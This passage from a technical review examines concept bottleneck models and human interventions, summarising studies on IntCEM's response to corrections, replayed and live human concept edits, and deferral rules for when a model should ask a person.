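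However, the corrections used to train IntCEM are always correct and always a definite yes or no. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that this training makes a model more receptive to any intervention, including a malicious one. It should also make the model more receptive to honest mistakes. The team cites the AIES paper and suggests that future work take the user's uncertainty into account.

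A more recent audit questions how much of IntCEM's advantage lies in its response to corrections at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, point out that a model can look good after corrections because it used them well or because it was already good before them. They measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and split the effect of corrections in two:

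error after = error before + harm − useful gain

Harm is the average increase in error from corrections that make the prediction worse, and useful gain is the average decrease from those that improve it. Lai and colleagues gave IntCEM and a matched CEM the same starting prediction, so that they could compare only the models' responses to corrections. They then scaled both models' responses to cause equal harm on the data used for fitting.

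In the main comparison on breast ultrasound images, both models started from the CEM's predictions. IntCEM's final error was 0.043 higher than the CEM's because its corrections helped less, so it gave the right diagnosis about 4% less probability in relative terms. Lai and colleagues conclude that this comparison gives no evidence that IntCEM's training makes useful correction more widely available. But when both models started from IntCEM's predictions, IntCEM did better by 0.049, so the main comparison doesn't show that IntCEM responds worse to corrections in general.

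It also describes a model that nobody would deploy, since it combines one model's response to corrections with the other's initial predictions. When each model kept its own predictions, IntCEM's error after corrections was much lower, by 0.314, but nearly all of that gap (0.300) existed before any corrections were made. IntCEM would still have been the better choice for an ultrasound clinic, though mostly because its initial predictions were better, not because it made better use of the radiologist's corrections.

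On CUB, the scaled responses were practically equal from either starting point, and IntCEM's own predictions were slightly worse than the CEM's. This is compatible with the gains from 2023, because the scaled comparison on CUB covers only corrections of a single concept, while the 2023 experiments found gains of about 10% once roughly a quarter of the concepts had been corrected. But the CUB result means that a rising accuracy curve is weak evidence that a model has learned to accept corrections.

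The same check would be worth running on models trained with soft labels, where the initial advantage from blended images is still unmeasured. It would also need to include soft corrections, since the tests by Lai and colleagues and those of IntCEM used only the annotated yes-or-no values.

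## Using corrections from real people

In the last experiment in the AIES paper, Collins and colleagues used real people's doubts as interventions in CEMs, entering the probabilities that workers had given for the CUB-S photographs. They had trained some of these CEMs on yes-or-no labels and others on soft labels from the original CUB.

### Replaying recorded answers

The corrections were replayed from answers workers had given earlier, so nobody corrected a live model. The workers had seen a photograph and a question but no model's prediction, and they had answered every question whether or not a model needed the answer.

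The CEMs became less accurate when given these answers. Some answers changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, but others did the reverse. Training on soft labels reduced the drop in accuracy but did not remove it. CUB-S is a deliberately hard sample, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how the models would perform on ordinary photographs.

A worker's answer can make the model wrong even when the worker leans the right way. In the invented bird model from the first section, suppose that the bird does belong to the species, and that the model gives "striped chest" 0.9 and "hooked bill" 0.2. The species then gets 73%. A worker who can only half see the chest says 0.6 for "striped chest". Replacing the 0.9 with 0.6 lowers the species' probability to 45%, so the model now rejects the right species.

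Combining the two estimates could avoid this. If they were independent, and stripes were as likely as not to begin with, one could multiply their odds. The model's nine to one times the worker's three to two is 27 to 2, or 93%, so the worker's hesitant yes would raise the probability of stripes. The estimates aren't independent, because both are based on the same photograph, so 93% is probably too high. But 0.6 is right only if the worker has taken into account everything the model has.

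Skyline's results show that choosing better questions would not have prevented all of the harm. Skyline always picks the best remaining answer, so if that answer lowers the probability of the true species, every other answer would have lowered it at least as much. With the CUB-S answers, accuracy under Skyline rose quickly and then fell as the final answers were added. By then, no single remaining answer could help for some photographs. (Two answers that hurt separately might still help together, but Skyline cannot detect this.) A usable system would have to stop asking before that point, without knowing the species.

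Collins and colleagues name the colour of the upperparts as a typical late choice and suggest that future systems avoid such questions. A late choice may be harmless, though, since an answer that makes no difference would also come late. The order of concepts also depended on whether the CEM had trained on soft labels, so good questions for one model may not suit another.

### What people change in a live model

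Two later studies let people correct a working CBM. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, showed ten photographs of skin lesions to each of 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. The lesions were either malignant melanomas or seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. The model displayed its diagnosis and its concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could adjust each concept with a slider. In a second study, 104 lay people played blackjack with a CBM that suggested moves, and 52 of them could edit concepts such as the total value of their cards.

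The interventions often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Only 14 of the experts' 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not weigh the concepts the way people did. A doctor may correct a feature that matters a great deal to a dermatologist but has little effect on the model's diagnosis.

The final decisions were not clearly better either. The seven experts who intervened correctly diagnosed 78.6% of the lesions they saw, compared with 78.0% for the five who never intervened. With so few people, only a very large difference would have been detectable. In blackjack, intervening did not help significantly, although accuracy did rise among players whose model Furby and colleagues had deliberately weakened. Players did significantly better when they could see the concepts but not edit them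 than when they saw only the suggested move.

The experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 66% of the lesions where they intervened and on 82% of the others. The model was right on 70% of all the lesions. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions help people trust a model to the right degree, but the experts may equally have intervened because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

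Bogani and colleagues ran much larger studies, with 705 participants after exclusions. Some sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the rest told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right. The researchers assigned each person, mostly at random, to one of four kinds of help.

| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
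|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people can edit | 83% | 83% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of interventions, because those groups differed only in whether people could edit the concepts. Being able to edit them made a difference of at most one point. On the birds, both groups did significantly better than people working alone, but neither did significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer.

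Comparing individual judgements within the group that could edit gives a more favourable result. On the birds, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they changed none. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which is no real difference. The statistical analysis controlled for differences in people's ability and in the photographs' difficulty. It could not control for a person looking harder at a particular photograph, which could lead them both to change a concept and to get the species right.

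About a third of the people who could intervene never did (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the birds). Leaving them out raises the group's accuracy on the birds from 83% to 86%, which is barely significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the controls may have been more motivated, but they doubt that this explains everything, because leaving out those who never intervened made no comparable difference on the emails. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since extra effort may help more with unfamiliar sparrows than with familiar kinds of email.

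### How far people are from an oracle

An oracle that checked every concept would correct all the wrong ones and leave the rest alone. Bogani and colleagues measured how often people did each:

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |

People clearly aimed their changes at the model's mistakes, but they left most of the mistakes uncorrected. If a model got 20 of every 100 concepts wrong, people would correct about 7 and spoil 4 at the bird rates. At the email rates, they would correct about 4 and spoil 7, leaving more errors than before.

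This calculation assumes that people kept every change they made, but they could click a concept to see what happened and then click it back. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", and a participant who disagreed with the dataset about an email's tone wasn't necessarily wrong.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to benefit if they are unsure of the final answer, if the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and if they use the controls. The ideal user therefore doesn't know the species but can easily see whether the chest is striped, which makes them close to an oracle on the concepts. Every relevant feature was visible in the bird photographs, so we can learn little from the best result about the hidden tails and partly visible wings that worried Collins and colleagues.

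### Stating doubt to a live model

Neither study tested whether people do better when they can say how sure they are. In the study by Furby and colleagues, everyone who could intervene had sliders from 0 to 1, so there was no comparison group limited to yes-or-no corrections. Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the blackjack players' 243 interventions as "feature adjustments", but this category combines in-between values with repeated changes to the same concept. Also, someone who drags a slider to 0.5 may be unsure or may just want to see how the suggested move changes.

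In the studies by Bogani and colleagues, people could only switch a concept fully on or off. Participants rated their confidence in their own final classification, not in individual concepts, and the model never received the rating. Bogani and colleagues left out graded values because people might misread them and because a "partial degree of presence" seemed unnatural for a concept like a striped chest.

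Collins and colleagues wanted people to enter probabilities: 0.7 for "striped chest" should mean a 70% chance that the chest is striped, not that 70% of the chest has stripes. The worry about sliders is fair, because a slider labelled only "striped chest" doesn't make clear which is meant. A live test of stated uncertainty would need a clearer question and, ideally, three groups: people who can enter probabilities, people who can answer only yes or no, and people who can answer yes, no or "can't see the feature".

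The closest evidence comes from Chatterjee and colleagues, whose language models generally identified birds better when given the CUB workers' certainty words. Another of their experiments had a result similar to the late decline under Skyline. They gave each of three language models descriptions of 80 photographs of places such as parks and supermarkets, first with the three most relevant attributes and then with ten. Across the three models, the extra attributes turned 18 correct answers into wrong ones without certainty scores, but only 7 with them.

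Extra evidence can mislead a language model too, and stating how uncertain the evidence is can reduce this effect. But another AI model supplied the scores in that experiment. In a medical test, classifiers again supplied both the findings about a skin lesion and the confidence in them. Stating the confidence raised the language models' macro-F1 by 0.25 to 9.1 percentage points. None of these experiments had a person watch the model's answer and decide what to correct.

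### Deciding whom to trust

If people's answers sometimes make things worse, a system needs a way to decide when to request them. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a CBM to choose "present", "absent" or "ask the person" for each concept. The model can also leave the final answer to the person.

The rule for asking follows from the way they count losses. If the model answers, it loses 1 point when it is wrong. If it asks, it pays a fixed cost λ and loses 1 more point when the person is wrong. Write e_m for the probability that the model is wrong about this concept in this photograph, and e_h for the probability that the person is. The expected losses are:

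- model answers: e_m
- person answers: λ + e_h

The model should therefore ask when

e_h + λ < e_m

If the person is wrong 20% of the time and requesting a correction carries a penalty of 0.05, the model should request one only when its own chance of error is above 25%. If its chance of error is 10%, it should keep its own answer.

When a model picks the likelier answer on a yes-or-no concept, its own estimate of its chance of being wrong is at most 50%. Asking even a perfect expert is therefore not worthwhile once the penalty for asking reaches 0.5. For a person who is wrong 40% of the time, that limit falls to 0.1.

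The trained models followed the first half of this closely. On an artificial dataset with an expert who was always right, they passed 78% of concepts to the expert at a cost of 0.1, 48% at 0.2, and none at 0.5. Concept accuracy at those three costs was 99.6%, 97.3% and 83.9%.

Pugnana and colleagues conclude that there is no longer any advantage in asking people about concepts when they may get them wrong. For CUB, they used the workers' certainty marks to generate random answers, following the approach of Collins and colleagues, and assumed that the person always knew the species. When the penalty for asking was very small, the system reached almost perfect accuracy by having the person name the bird. At higher penalties, a model that could ask about concepts identified the species no better than one that couldn't.

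This conclusion depends on how the simulated people make mistakes. Their errors follow the certainty marks, but Saralajew and colleagues found in their audit that those marks hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real workers may make mistakes on different concepts, which the model may predict well or poorly.

The second possibility is more worrying, and there is a hint of it in the paper's main example. For a photograph of a sparrow, the model selected five of the 112 concepts for human input. Grass partly covers the bird's underparts, its bill isn't clearly cone-shaped, and its back is barely visible, so a person would have trouble with these concepts too. The answers still led the model to the right species, although some were wrong. In general, human input helps a model only where the person can identify something that the model can't.

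The rule also treats errors on all concepts equally, even though some concepts barely affect the final answer. It relies on what the model learned in training about when people go wrong, and ignores how sure a person says they are. The system could use a stated probability as well. If a well-calibrated person says they are 70% sure, their chance of error is 30%. The person has already been asked, so the system no longer needs to weigh the burden of asking, and should accept the answer only if its own chance of error is above 30%. This would combine the proposal of Collins and colleagues with deferral, but how well it worked would depend on how well calibrated people are.

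### Photographs unlike the training data

People's help should be most valuable when a model is given an unfamiliar input, such as an image from a new scanner. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning: Concept Interventions under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which Jamnik co-wrote with Espinosa Zarlenga and three others, studies this situation. In this field, "leakage" means information that reaches f alongside the concepts.

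Leakage could matter here because the CEM's vectors come from the image even after a person corrects a concept. If the image is unlike anything in the training data, the vector may be misleading even if the person is right. A CBM that passes on only the concept values avoids this problem, because the person's number fully replaces the model's.

The study by Furby and colleagues gives a small example of real people correcting a CBM. They trained a weakened blackjack model on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design, then had people use it with standard cards. People's interventions raised this model's accuracy or left it unchanged, but made the study's accurate model less accurate.
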